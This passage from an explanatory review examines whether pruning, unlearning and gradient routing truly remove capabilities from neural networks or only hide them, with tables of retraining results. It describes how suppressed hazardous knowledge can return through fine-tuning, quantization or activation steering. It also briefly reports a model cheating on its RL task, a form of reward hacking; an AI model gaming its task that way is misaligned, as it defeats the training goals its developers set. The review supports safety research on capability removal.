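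The study used three methods. *Gradient ascent* trains the network to do worse on the chosen clause. The *task vector* method trains a copy to do better on the clause, then moves the original network's weights in the opposite direction. *Distillation* trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the clause.

After each erasure, they retrained the network for up to 60 steps and counted the clause as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time. The table gives the share of runs that reached this level:

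| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on other clauses, no shared variables | Retrained on other clauses, some shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 6% |

In the last two columns, the retraining data contained no examples of the erased clause. After gradient ascent or the task vector method, the networks must therefore have kept something about it, which makes it a hidden capability. With shared variables, the task vector networks that recovered did so in a median of only 6 steps.

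Of these networks, the distilled one is closest to a network that never learned the clause. When the researchers retrained on the erased clause itself, with no shared variables, the distilled network took a median of 17 steps to reach 80%, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task vector method. Hidden knowledge gave the other two networks a real but modest head start, and someone who saw only that a network recovered in 17 steps could easily have concluded that it had kept the clause.

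The weights help explain the difference. Gradient ascent and the task vector method barely changed the pattern of weights for each clause, while the distilled network's pattern was essentially unrelated to the original. The first two methods had changed the network just enough to stop it detecting the clause.

Kodama and colleagues also tested whether retraining had reversed that push or only moved the weights at random. For each neuron and clause, they calculated how much of the change during retraining lay along the same line as the change during erasure. For the erased clause, the average was at least 0.98 out of 1 after retraining on other clauses, whereas random changes to the four weights per clause would average about 0.42. They suggest that the clauses share parts of their encoding, so improving the others pulls the shared parts back towards their original values.

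This measure gives the direction of the change but not its distance. A tiny step back, a complete return and a step further away would all score 1. The return of the behaviour suggests that the weights moved back, though not necessarily all the way. The 80% criterion counts only correct detections, so a network that had begun to answer "true" more often in general could also pass. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the distilled networks rarely passed after the same retraining.

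### Networks that match until they are retrained

Two networks can give the same outputs and still respond differently to retraining. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* that a single training step on the output layer can be enough to separate them.

Suppose a pruned network and a network that never learned about locks give identical answers, so they make the same error on a training question. One step on the output layer changes the answer to a second question by

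−learning rate × error signal × s

where s is the similarity between the two questions inside the network, calculated by multiplying their internal features together and adding up the products. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the error signal −0.3. If s is 0.9 in the pruned network and 0.1 in the other, the second answer moves by 0.027 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. One lesson about locks therefore has nine times as much effect on the other question in the pruned network, because its features still group the questions together.

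Dolgova and colleagues also show that removing parts of a network may not be enough to make it match one that never saw the unwanted data. In their example, a network trained on all the data relies on a simple shortcut. A network trained from scratch without some fraction of the data, however small, learns a different feature that the first network never had. Zeroing units can't add that feature. A pruned network may therefore differ from one that never learned the capability, even if nothing of the capability remains, and a difference in how the two retrain doesn't necessarily mean that the pruned network has hidden knowledge.

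Larger networks can also contain hidden information. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested ways of making image classifiers forget and found that most only suppressed the information, which could still be recovered from intermediate layers even when the outputs suggested that the method had worked.

### From small networks to language models

The small networks prove that a network can retain a capability that its output doesn't show, but they don't establish how often this happens in language models or how much retraining would reverse it. Behaviour in these networks was suppressed or erased through training, not by deleting units chosen by inclusion probability. In the logical networks, one neuron can encode several clauses, so deleting it to remove one clause could damage the others.

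The features in *Hidden, Not Deleted* were independent of one another, which is why training on the others gradually erased B. Knowledge in a language model is much more connected. Facts about locks help with questions about keys, doors and burglary, so ordinary training might preserve those facts. A language model also has many more layers and directions in which information could survive, and backup components that can take over from a missing unit.

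The result changed when Samanta and colleagues added one more trainable layer, with the encoder still fixed. Restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688. The middle layer had changed during suppression, so the restored bias and output weights no longer matched it.

The researchers also tested a very small transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Raising the bias for a suppressed token increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They don't treat this as evidence that the model had recovered the ability to use the token correctly, because raising a token's bias makes that token more probable whatever the input.

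Estimating how much of a capability survives in a language model requires retraining the model alongside a reference model and comparing the two. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) does this for models after unlearning.

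## Retraining language models after pruning or unlearning

Language models often regain a lost behaviour after a little retraining. In many experiments the retraining data taught that behaviour, so the models may have relearned it. The best evidence of hidden knowledge comes from *unlearning*, in which researchers adjust a model's weights so that it stops showing chosen knowledge, usually without deleting any units. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained such models on some of the lost facts, and the models also recovered lost facts that were not in the retraining data. Experiments on pruned language models provide weaker evidence, because the researchers either retrained on the task they had pruned away or did not retrain at all.

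### What a retraining test needs

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-choice questions correctly, and pruning lowers its score to 27%, about what guessing would give. After some retraining, the pruned model scores 70%. To interpret that score, one also needs to know how well a model of similar general ability that never learned the answers does after the same retraining. Here are three possible results, all from after retraining:

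| Original model | Pruned model | Model that never learned the answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 30% | Pruning mostly hid the answers |
| 80% | 70% | 68% | The retraining data taught the answers |
| 80% | 31% | 30% | This retraining uncovered nothing hidden |

A simple summary is

share recovered = (P − C) / (O − C)

where P is the pruned model's score, O is the original model's and C is the score of the control, the model that never learned the answers. The share is 0.80 in the top row, 0.17 in the middle row and 0.02 in the bottom row. The middle figure is the least reliable, because it divides by a gap of only 12 points.

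To avoid the situation in the middle row, the retraining data should not contain the tested answers or anything from which the model could work them out. This may be impossible for a broad skill, in which case researchers can compare how quickly the pruned model and the control learn it. If the pruned model needs 20 training steps to reach 60% and the control needs 200, the pruned model probably kept something useful. If both need about 200, there is no sign that it did. Researchers should count training examples as well as steps, since the number of examples per step can vary. They should also tune the learning rate separately for each model, because a poor choice can make a hidden capability look absent.

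### Testing facts that the retraining data leave out

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had the year been 1949, a model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. After successful unlearning, the weights in the two worlds should differ only through the randomness of training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity says nothing about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use retraining to look for leftover information:

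1. Collect facts that a model can't work out from one another, and divide them into five sets of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five sets.
3. Retrain the model on four of the sets, a total of 628 facts.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

The retraining facts don't reveal the answers to the test facts, but the unlearning method suppressed both. If it did so by a shared route, such as making the model answer badly on the whole topic, then retraining on the first set may also restore the model's answers on the second.

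Their main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned three of the four sets of facts during its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, answers to general exam questions, and knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. The researchers first had to teach it the fourth, which paired invented names with random birth years.

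The researchers tested three unlearning methods. *Gradient difference* trains the model to do worse on the chosen facts while trying to preserve its performance on other text. *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted topic. The third trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they kept each method mild enough that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

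Every method had a recovery rate above 88% for the facts from the original training. For the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%.

The recovery rate is P/O, where P is the unlearned model's score after retraining and O is the original model's score. It overstates how much knowledge came back because it doesn't subtract C, the score a model could get without knowing the facts. If O were 80% and C were 30%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that P was about 70% and that the share of knowledge recovered, (P − C)/(O − C), was about 81%. Most of the knowledge would still have been hidden rather than removed, so the main conclusion still holds.

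The correction matters more for the birthdays. A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, whatever the original model's accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, and the paper's margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with none of the knowledge coming back, and doesn't show that a third of it did.

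Only the birthdays have a control of this kind. For the other facts, the argument depends on the facts being unrelated, which is plausible for dates. For example, the wrong options for the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain are all within four years of the right one, so a vague idea of the period would help little. It is less certain that the exam questions are unrelated, because they can draw on the same background knowledge.

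Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until the model was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, which lowered accuracy on the chosen birthdays to 35%. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

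Small flaws in the data can change whether retraining recovers information. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After the researchers replaced the duplicates in response to a reviewer's question, retraining failed to recover most of the information for two of the three methods.

The difference between birthdays and older facts is a reason for caution about experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found another sign that knowledge from fine-tuning differs from knowledge from original training. They trained a probe to recognise texts that Pythia-70M, a small language model, had memorised during its original training.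 When they fine-tuned the model to memorise a new text, the probe did no better than chance at almost every layer.

A low score on the held-out facts doesn't prove that they were removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Pruning zeroes one set of units, which affects all the facts at once, so the test may suit pruned models quite well. But it can't cover a skill such as coding, because almost any coding example teaches something useful for the others.

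### Retraining on the task itself

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran one of the best-known retraining experiments on pruned language models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three small models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, the simple ranking that Antverg and Belinkov had tested in m-BERT. They then pruned the top half of the neurons and retrained the models on data that taught the lost labelling task.

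The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true names it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and pruning | Before | After pruning | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top-ranked half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top-ranked half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
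| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two passes through the retraining data, which is not obviously fast. The data contained about 15,000 sentences with more than 7,000 labelled places, and the model had originally learned the whole task from the same data in three passes. A fair control would be a copy of DistilBERT that had never learned to label names. Without that control, the experiment doesn't show whether the capability was hidden or relearned.

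The pruning was also far from selective. The researchers removed neurons chosen for their response to places, but the score of 0.034 covers all kinds of names. When they chose neurons for people's names instead, the overall score fell to 0.037. Removing any half of a small model's neurons may break the task, and the paper reports no random pruning of DistilBERT that would rule this out.

The DistilGPT2 experiment included a comparison with random pruning, and the result counts against the ranking. Pruning the top-ranked neurons did much less damage than pruning at random. If the task depended on those neurons, pruning them should have done more. Lo and colleagues point out that the model recovered faster after targeted pruning, but it also had much less to recover. By the end of retraining, both versions scored higher than before pruning, so DistilGPT2 had not finished learning the task when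 it was pruned, and some of the "recovery" was ordinary further training.

The pruned neurons may not have stayed at zero. The procedure sets their weights to zero and then retrains the model without holding them there, and zeroed weights can grow back under some conditions. It is also hard to say exactly what the researchers zeroed, because the paper's numbering implies that each neuron is one number in a layer's output, as in the m-BERT probing experiments.

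They also report that the pruned concept moved from the last layers towards the middle ones, into neurons that had responded to similar words. Part of this shift follows from how they measured it. They scored each neuron by its rank and had pruned the top half of the ranking. If the pruned neurons stayed mostly silent, others had to take their places in the ranking, even if the model relearned nothing.

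### Pruning one skill and keeping the rest

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a more selective method. They wanted to remove a model's ability to write code while keeping its ability to handle ordinary text, so they gave every neuron a score:

score = average size of activation on code / (average size of activation on ordinary text + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6. Each round of pruning removed the 2% of neurons with the highest scores. The scores were then recalculated, because other parts of a model can take over the function of pruned neurons.

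In OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, the largest model the researchers tested this way, an early stage of pruning cut accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on ordinary text. Further pruning increased the losses to about 80% and 20%. This difference is good evidence that some neurons matter more for code than for other text. The results also show how much the two skills overlap, since the researchers couldn't remove most of the model's coding ability without damaging its performance on ordinary text.

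Neurons were most specialised in models trained with *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training. When feed-forward neurons were pruned from a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model trained with dropout, the drops in accuracy on code and on ordinary text differed by up to 60 percentage points. In a Pythia model of similar size trained without it, the largest difference was 46 points. Pochinkov and Schoots expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage a network to build spare copies of its functions. The two models differ in other ways too, so dropout may not be the cause.

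They suggest that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they did not test this because retraining large models is expensive. Their method sets a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights to zero together, which usually prevents ordinary training from reviving it. Any recovery would have to come from the remaining neurons. These include neurons that are active on both code and ordinary text, which could give a pruned model a large head start in relearning to code.

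Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, give a reason to expect such overlap. In a small Gemma model, they found neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers, and they argue that pruning such neurons harms other abilities. One of their methods changes no weights. It checks whether the model's activations fall in a region typical of the unwanted skill and, if they do, replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid.

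For most of the skills they tested, this cut performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. Yet the capability was intact, and switching off the check would restore performance without any training. A large, selective drop in performance is therefore no evidence that a method has removed a capability.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

Unlearning can hide knowledge by training a network to suppress it. Suppose one neuron raises the score of a correct answer by 0.5. An unlearning method could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave the neuron alone and train another to lower the score by 0.5. The output would be the same in both cases, but in the second the model would still hold the answer.

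Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such suppressing neurons in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They estimated each neuron's contribution to a correct answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of −0.1, for example, contributes −0.2. After most unlearning methods, negative contributions grew more than positive ones fell. This fits suppression better than erasure, though the estimate only roughly predicts the effect of switching a neuron off.

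Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative contributions from growing, and called the result SSIUU. They then retrained each unlearned model in two ways. One used 10% of the forgotten questions, which were about celebrities, and tested the model on the rest. The other used 1,000 general instructions unrelated to those questions. These are the highest scores during retraining:

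| Unlearning method | Retrained on 10% of the forgotten questions | Retrained on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 18% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. The researchers tested only questions the model had got wrong after unlearning, so every method scored 0% before retraining. A model that forgot its earlier choices and guessed again would therefore rise to 33% without recovering any knowledge. The scores of 48% to 68% suggest that hidden knowledge returned, but none of the scores in the right-hand column do. A score of 15% mostly means the model kept giving the same wrong answers. Several of the unrounded scores equal fractions such as 13/19 and 10/19, so the test sets may have been very small.

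The clearest recovery from unrelated data was in a Qwen model of the same size, whose score rose to 64% when it was trained on the unrelated instructions after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent had also cut its accuracy from 75% to 36%, close to guessing, on celebrity questions it was supposed to still answer correctly. It had probably damaged the model's ability to answer such questions without removing the facts, and general training then repaired that ability.

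Comparing SSIUU with gradient difference is still informative, because SSIUU is gradient difference with one penalty added. On a second set of questions, about invented authors, retraining raised the average overlap with the correct answers from 18% to 32% after unlearning with SSIUU, and from 19% to 45% after unlearning with gradient difference. SSIUU seems to have left less to recover, but without comparison to a model that never learned about the authors, we can't tell how much of the remaining rise was relearning rather than recovery.

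If unlearning has trained some neurons to suppress a behaviour, gates fitted to reproduce that behaviour would tend to switch those neurons off, giving them low inclusion probabilities. Pruning the low-probability units to compress the model could then bring the behaviour back. Retraining a pruned model to refuse certain questions could also create suppressing neurons, though pruning alone can't, since it only removes units.

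Suppression can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. After one of their edits to Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy found a probe that classified every held-out text wrongly. Reversing its answers would have made them all correct, so the information was still there, although the 0% accuracy alone might have suggested it was gone.

### How quickly knowledge returns

When retraining data contain the lost knowledge, only the speed of recovery can suggest that a model kept some of it. Rupa and Andy measured this speed in a four-layer model with about 810,000 parameters, which they had trained to complete a sentence containing a secret. They edited different parts of the model to suppress the secret, then trained it on the secret again until the probability of the right completion exceeded 0.90. This took one to three steps, depending on which part they had edited.

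The step counts alone don't support their conclusion that a secret that returns in one step had not been removed. The unedited model took two steps by the same count, even though it already completed the sentence almost perfectly, so differences of a step or two mean little. They also don't report how many steps a model that had never learned the secret would need. Any trained model of this size may memorise a single short string quickly.

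Another experiment did include an untrained control and used 50 steps of training on background text without the secret. The secret's probability never exceeded 0.0026 in the edited model and stayed below 0.016 in the control. The secret came back only when the training data contained it, as expected if the edit had removed it, though a well-hidden secret could produce the same result.

A version with nine secrets gives stronger evidence that a model can keep traces of what it memorised. Rupa and Andy trained this model to imitate a clean one that had never memorised any of the secrets. Afterwards it almost never produced them, just like the clean model. But a probe could still distinguish the memorised openings from similar ones with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% in the clean model. The logical networks that Kodama and colleagues distilled kept far less of the erased clause, but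 unlike this model, they started from random weights. Imitating a clean model may not be enough to remove the traces when training starts from the old weights.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, introduced an unlearning method called LOCUS that is meant to make recovery slower. It has three stages:

1. **Find the components involved.** Swap activations between a hazardous question and a harmless one on the same topic, and see which swaps change how strongly the model favours the correct answer.
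2. **Weaken the relevant directions.** Within those components, find the directions in which hazardous and harmless questions differ most, remove the part that overlaps with general abilities, and reduce the weights' response to what is left.
3. **Train the model to forget.** Change only a small share of the weights, and avoid changes that would affect general abilities.

LOCUS lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on hazardous questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from 62.1% to 38.9%, while keeping 95.8% of the model's general performance. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the model still had more than a third of its original advantage over guessing before any retraining.

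In the search for components in the Qwen model, the top 20% accounted for about 58% of the measured effect and the top 40% for about 79%, with the rest spread thinly over many others. Allowing LOCUS to edit 5% of the weights instead of 1% lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by only another 2.4 percentage points, while general performance fell from 96% to 92%. Pruning the few most important units in such a model would probably leave much of the effect intact.

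Das and Roy started each unlearned model from about 40% accuracy, so that a method that had forgotten less would not seem to recover faster, and then trained it briefly on the hazardous subjects. All the models recovered. LOCUS was generally slower than the other methods, but its accuracy still rose substantially, and Das and Roy describe the recovery as delayed, not prevented. They did not compare these models with one that had never learned the subjects, so the result ranks the methods but doesn't show how close any of them came to removing the capability.

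Pushing the models' activations in a chosen direction, without changing any weights, also raised accuracy. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the retraining result, because such a push is unlikely to supply the answers to hundreds of questions.

### Whether recovery proves anything

A sceptic could reply that any capable language model can learn from data, so regaining a skill after pruning shows only that the model can still learn, an ability the pruning was not meant to remove.

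This is a sound objection to the DistilBERT experiment and to counting the steps needed to relearn a secret. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger's result, because their retraining data did not contain the tested facts. The sceptic would have to explain how a model could relearn the year of one event from the years of hundreds of unrelated ones. Some models also regain knowledge without any retraining. Rupa and Andy cite work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which *quantization*, the rounding of weights to save memory, undid unlearning. Rounding adds no new knowledge to a model, so the knowledge must have been there already.

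Whether a behaviour was hidden or relearned matters in practice, even though its return is unwelcome either way, because the two happen under different conditions. Relearning a dangerous skill requires data that teach it, and a developer may be able to control who has access to those data. Hidden knowledge could return by accident, when a customer fine-tunes the model for something harmless or compresses it to run on a cheaper computer.

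Slow recovery is no more conclusive than fast recovery, because some methods can make fine-tuning difficult without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by one such method, RepNoise. After they searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, its accuracy on the held-out questions was as good as that of the original model after fine-tuning. If they had tried only a few settings, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

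The sceptic's objection is harder to answer for a skill such as coding, where nearly all relevant data teach the skill. Even a model that had never seen code could learn to code, so a pruned model may relearn it too, but should need about as many examples as that model does. Testing this requires a control with the same general ability but no training on code, and the most direct way to get one is to train a second model from scratch on data without code. This is expensive for a large language model, and none of these experiments on pruned or unlearned language models compared relearning speed with such a control.

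## Networks trained to keep a capability in chosen units

Removal should be easiest when developers decide where a capability will go before the network learns it. They reserve some units, train the network so that data on the unwanted capability mainly changes those units, and delete the units after training. They then don't need to infer the capability's location from inclusion probabilities, probes or ablations.

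These experiments also include, as a control, a second network trained from scratch on *filtered data*, which leave out the unwanted material. The work on pruned language models lacked this control.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the basic method in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so some examples change only some of the weights. The mask changes what the network learns from an example without affecting the network's output for that example.

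They tested the method on a small language model trained on children's stories. The unwanted material was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add neurons with random starting weights to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the network from scratch. On chosen words in the forest stories, lower the learning rate for the original neurons in those layers, possibly below zero, while the added neurons learn normally.
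3. **Ablate.** Delete the added neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the general damage.

Cloud and colleagues then retrained each model on 64 forest stories. When they had labelled all the forest stories in the training data, the filtered model resisted retraining best. RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations, lost most of its effect. Gradient routing matched RMU only after they corrected for its overall harm to the model.

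When some labels were missing, gradient routing reduced the model's ability on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after retraining, although the routed model was also worse at other stories. Filtering treats an unlabelled forest story as harmless and trains the whole network on it.

They explain this by *absorption*. Once the added neurons have learned from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones, so the other neurons have less error to correct. If the error signal on an unlabelled story falls from −0.3 to −0.05, the other neurons change only a sixth as much. Absorption should also make redundant copies of a behaviour less likely, and these copies are the main obstacle to finding its units afterwards.

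Cloud and colleagues' test on a model with 700 million parameters is harder to interpret. They routed 20 virology terms, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general text. After some training on general text to repair the damage and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above on general text. Some of the damage to virology lasted, but retraining on two examples is a very weak attempt to recover the capability.

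### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text.

| Training examples | Units that take part | Weights that change |
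|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Only those of the reserved units |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All except the reserved units | All except those of the reserved units |
| The remaining articles, treated as unlabelled | All | All |

For biology articles, the computer calculates every gradient as usual, then discards those for weights outside the reserved units. The network learns to work without those units from the random 10% of other articles. After training, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero, which normally prevents further training from restoring those units.

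They compared this model with two filtered ones. The *weak filter* removed only biology articles, while the *strict filter* also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Model | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
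| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The masked model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, and the RMU model about a tenth. The filtered models needed about as much as the masked one, so the masked model seems to have mostly relearned biology, whereas RMU had mostly hidden it.

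However, the masked model was slightly worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose initial training they had stopped early, when their general performance was similar to the masked model's. The masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one to recover fully, but improved faster at first. They suggest that masking had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

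A more serious qualification is that the masked network never learned biology well. Even before the researchers deleted the reserved units, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Masking had partly prevented the capability from forming, much as filtering does. Before deletion, a network trained with looser masking matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computation, and after deletion it matched one trained with 12%. But the retraining test used the strict version, so it doesn't show how quickly a network that had once known biology well would relearn it after deletion.

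Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted capability. In one run, they left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on just under a million Spanish tokens. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish may also be unusually easy to separate, because it has so many words of its own.

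### A separate module for each subject

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a large shared core and a small module for each subject. The core and a subject's module both process text on that subject. Training on this text always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time. To remove a subject, they switch off its module.

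They scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training would produce the same loss. A score of 0.77 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 77% of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, they removed some topics and then retrained briefly on them:

| Method | Score on removed topics | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
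| Filtered data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning by making the model's predictions uncertain | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models score 0.78 before retraining, because they can learn most of what they need to predict these stories from stories on other topics. A score of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of a failure to remove the topics. Retraining raised the scores of the modular and filtered models by 0.09 each, so there is no sign that the modular network had kept anything extra.

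Roland and colleagues found similar agreement with filtering on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When they labelled only half the training data for an 800-million-parameter model, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They retrained these larger models on only about half a million tokens per subject, and warn that more data would bring back part of the capability even in filtered models.

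Routing a behaviour to chosen neurons matters more than deleting them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to a trained model, trained it further, and then deleted one set. The model almost never cheated on its task if they had routed the detected cheating to the deleted set, but cheated about 22% of the time if both sets had learned from everything. They explain the difference by absorption, but describe their evidence for it as weak.

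### When a small set of connections is enough

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tried to concentrate a behaviour in a model that had already learned it. The method works on connections between attention heads and other components, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated importance to the behaviour.
2. Close the weakest ones, starting with 30% of those left. A closed connection carries the signal from a similar prompt with a different answer.
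3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the model's output through the remaining connections matches the original model's. The original weights stay frozen.
4. Keep the cut only if performance on the behaviour and on general text stays within set limits. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Across four behaviours and eight models, the final set of connections was smaller than the one found by the best standard method in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the search without training the adapter gave larger sets in 29 of the 32 cases. Training therefore changed both how the model could produce the behaviour and how well the search could find it.

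Even when a small set of connections is sufficient for a behaviour, the rest of the network may still support it. Training requires the small set to work alone but does not penalise other connections that support the same behaviour. The frozen weights also still contain the original mechanism, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

Senthil Kumar tested the rest of the network by closing the small set of connections and leaving everything else open. On the name-completion task about Alice and John, median accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.52, about chance. Closing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. On two other tasks, repeating a sequence and completing Python documentation, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

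This is much better evidence for removal than sufficiency alone, but closed connections still carry a signal that favours a wrong answer. That signal might override some ability in the rest of the network to produce the right answer. Retraining might also strengthen any such ability, and the test did not include it.

Backup heads are one place where such an ability could survive. In GPT-2, the small set included all three main heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified for the name task, but left out three of the eight backups. Deleting only the heads in the small set would leave those three backups in the model, where they could be used in retraining.

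### Concentration during ordinary training

Behaviours can also become concentrated in fewer neurons during ordinary training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement through one training run of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten runs of a 410-million-parameter one. The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, but the number of neurons responsible for it usually kept falling long afterwards.

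At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the sentence's subject. They then estimated how many of the top-ranked ones they needed for two effects. Replacing those neurons' activations with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in activations from a sentence whose subject had the other number had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the other verb form. The table shows the larger model and five of the ten smaller runs:

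| Run | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 555 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410 million, seed 1 | 462 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410 million, seed 2 | 345 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410 million, seed 9 | 472 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410 million, seed 3 | 491 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410 million, seed 4 | 446 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Six of the ten smaller runs ended with between 6 and 29 neurons, like seed 1 in the table. The neuron counts for seeds 2 and 9 rose again late in training, but these runs mostly kept the neurons they had been using. Seeds 3 and 4 had sudden rises in training loss, and their neuron counts jumped at the same points. Seed 3 kept its ability to make verbs agree throughout, but seed 4 lost much of that ability and had to relearn it.

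After these disruptions, the behaviour depended on almost entirely different neurons. None of the 12 neurons that seed 3 used at step 50,000 were among its final 30, and only one of seed 4's 35 was among its final 255. A list of neurons from step 50,000 would therefore have been nearly useless for pruning the finished model. Retraining after pruning might also move the behaviour to different neurons, but the study did not test this.

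Even a concentrated behaviour may depend partly on other components of the network. The counts cover only neurons at the subject, and those neurons need to account for only half of the effect. For the finished billion-parameter model, the researchers also assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb, and another attention head still carried part of the signal.

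### What a prior can do during training

A spike-and-slab prior applied during training could concentrate a function in fewer units, because the weights can adjust while the prior penalises each unit that stays, whereas a prior on the gates of a finished network can only describe where the function already lies. This is an inference, since none of these studies used a spike-and-slab prior during training. The nearest evidence is Senthil Kumar's finding that the search reached much smaller sets when some weights could change.

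Another of Senthil Kumar's experiments is a reason for caution about training the gates and the adapter together without the repeated cuts and checks, which is closer to how Jantre and colleagues train their networks. This approach produced no acceptable set of connections in 20 of the 32 cases, although 5 of the 12 sets it did produce were smaller than those from the full method. Cutting gradually also mattered. For the smallest sets, closing all the unwanted connections at once and then training the adapter gave a median accuracy of only 0.026, compared with 0.965 for the full method.

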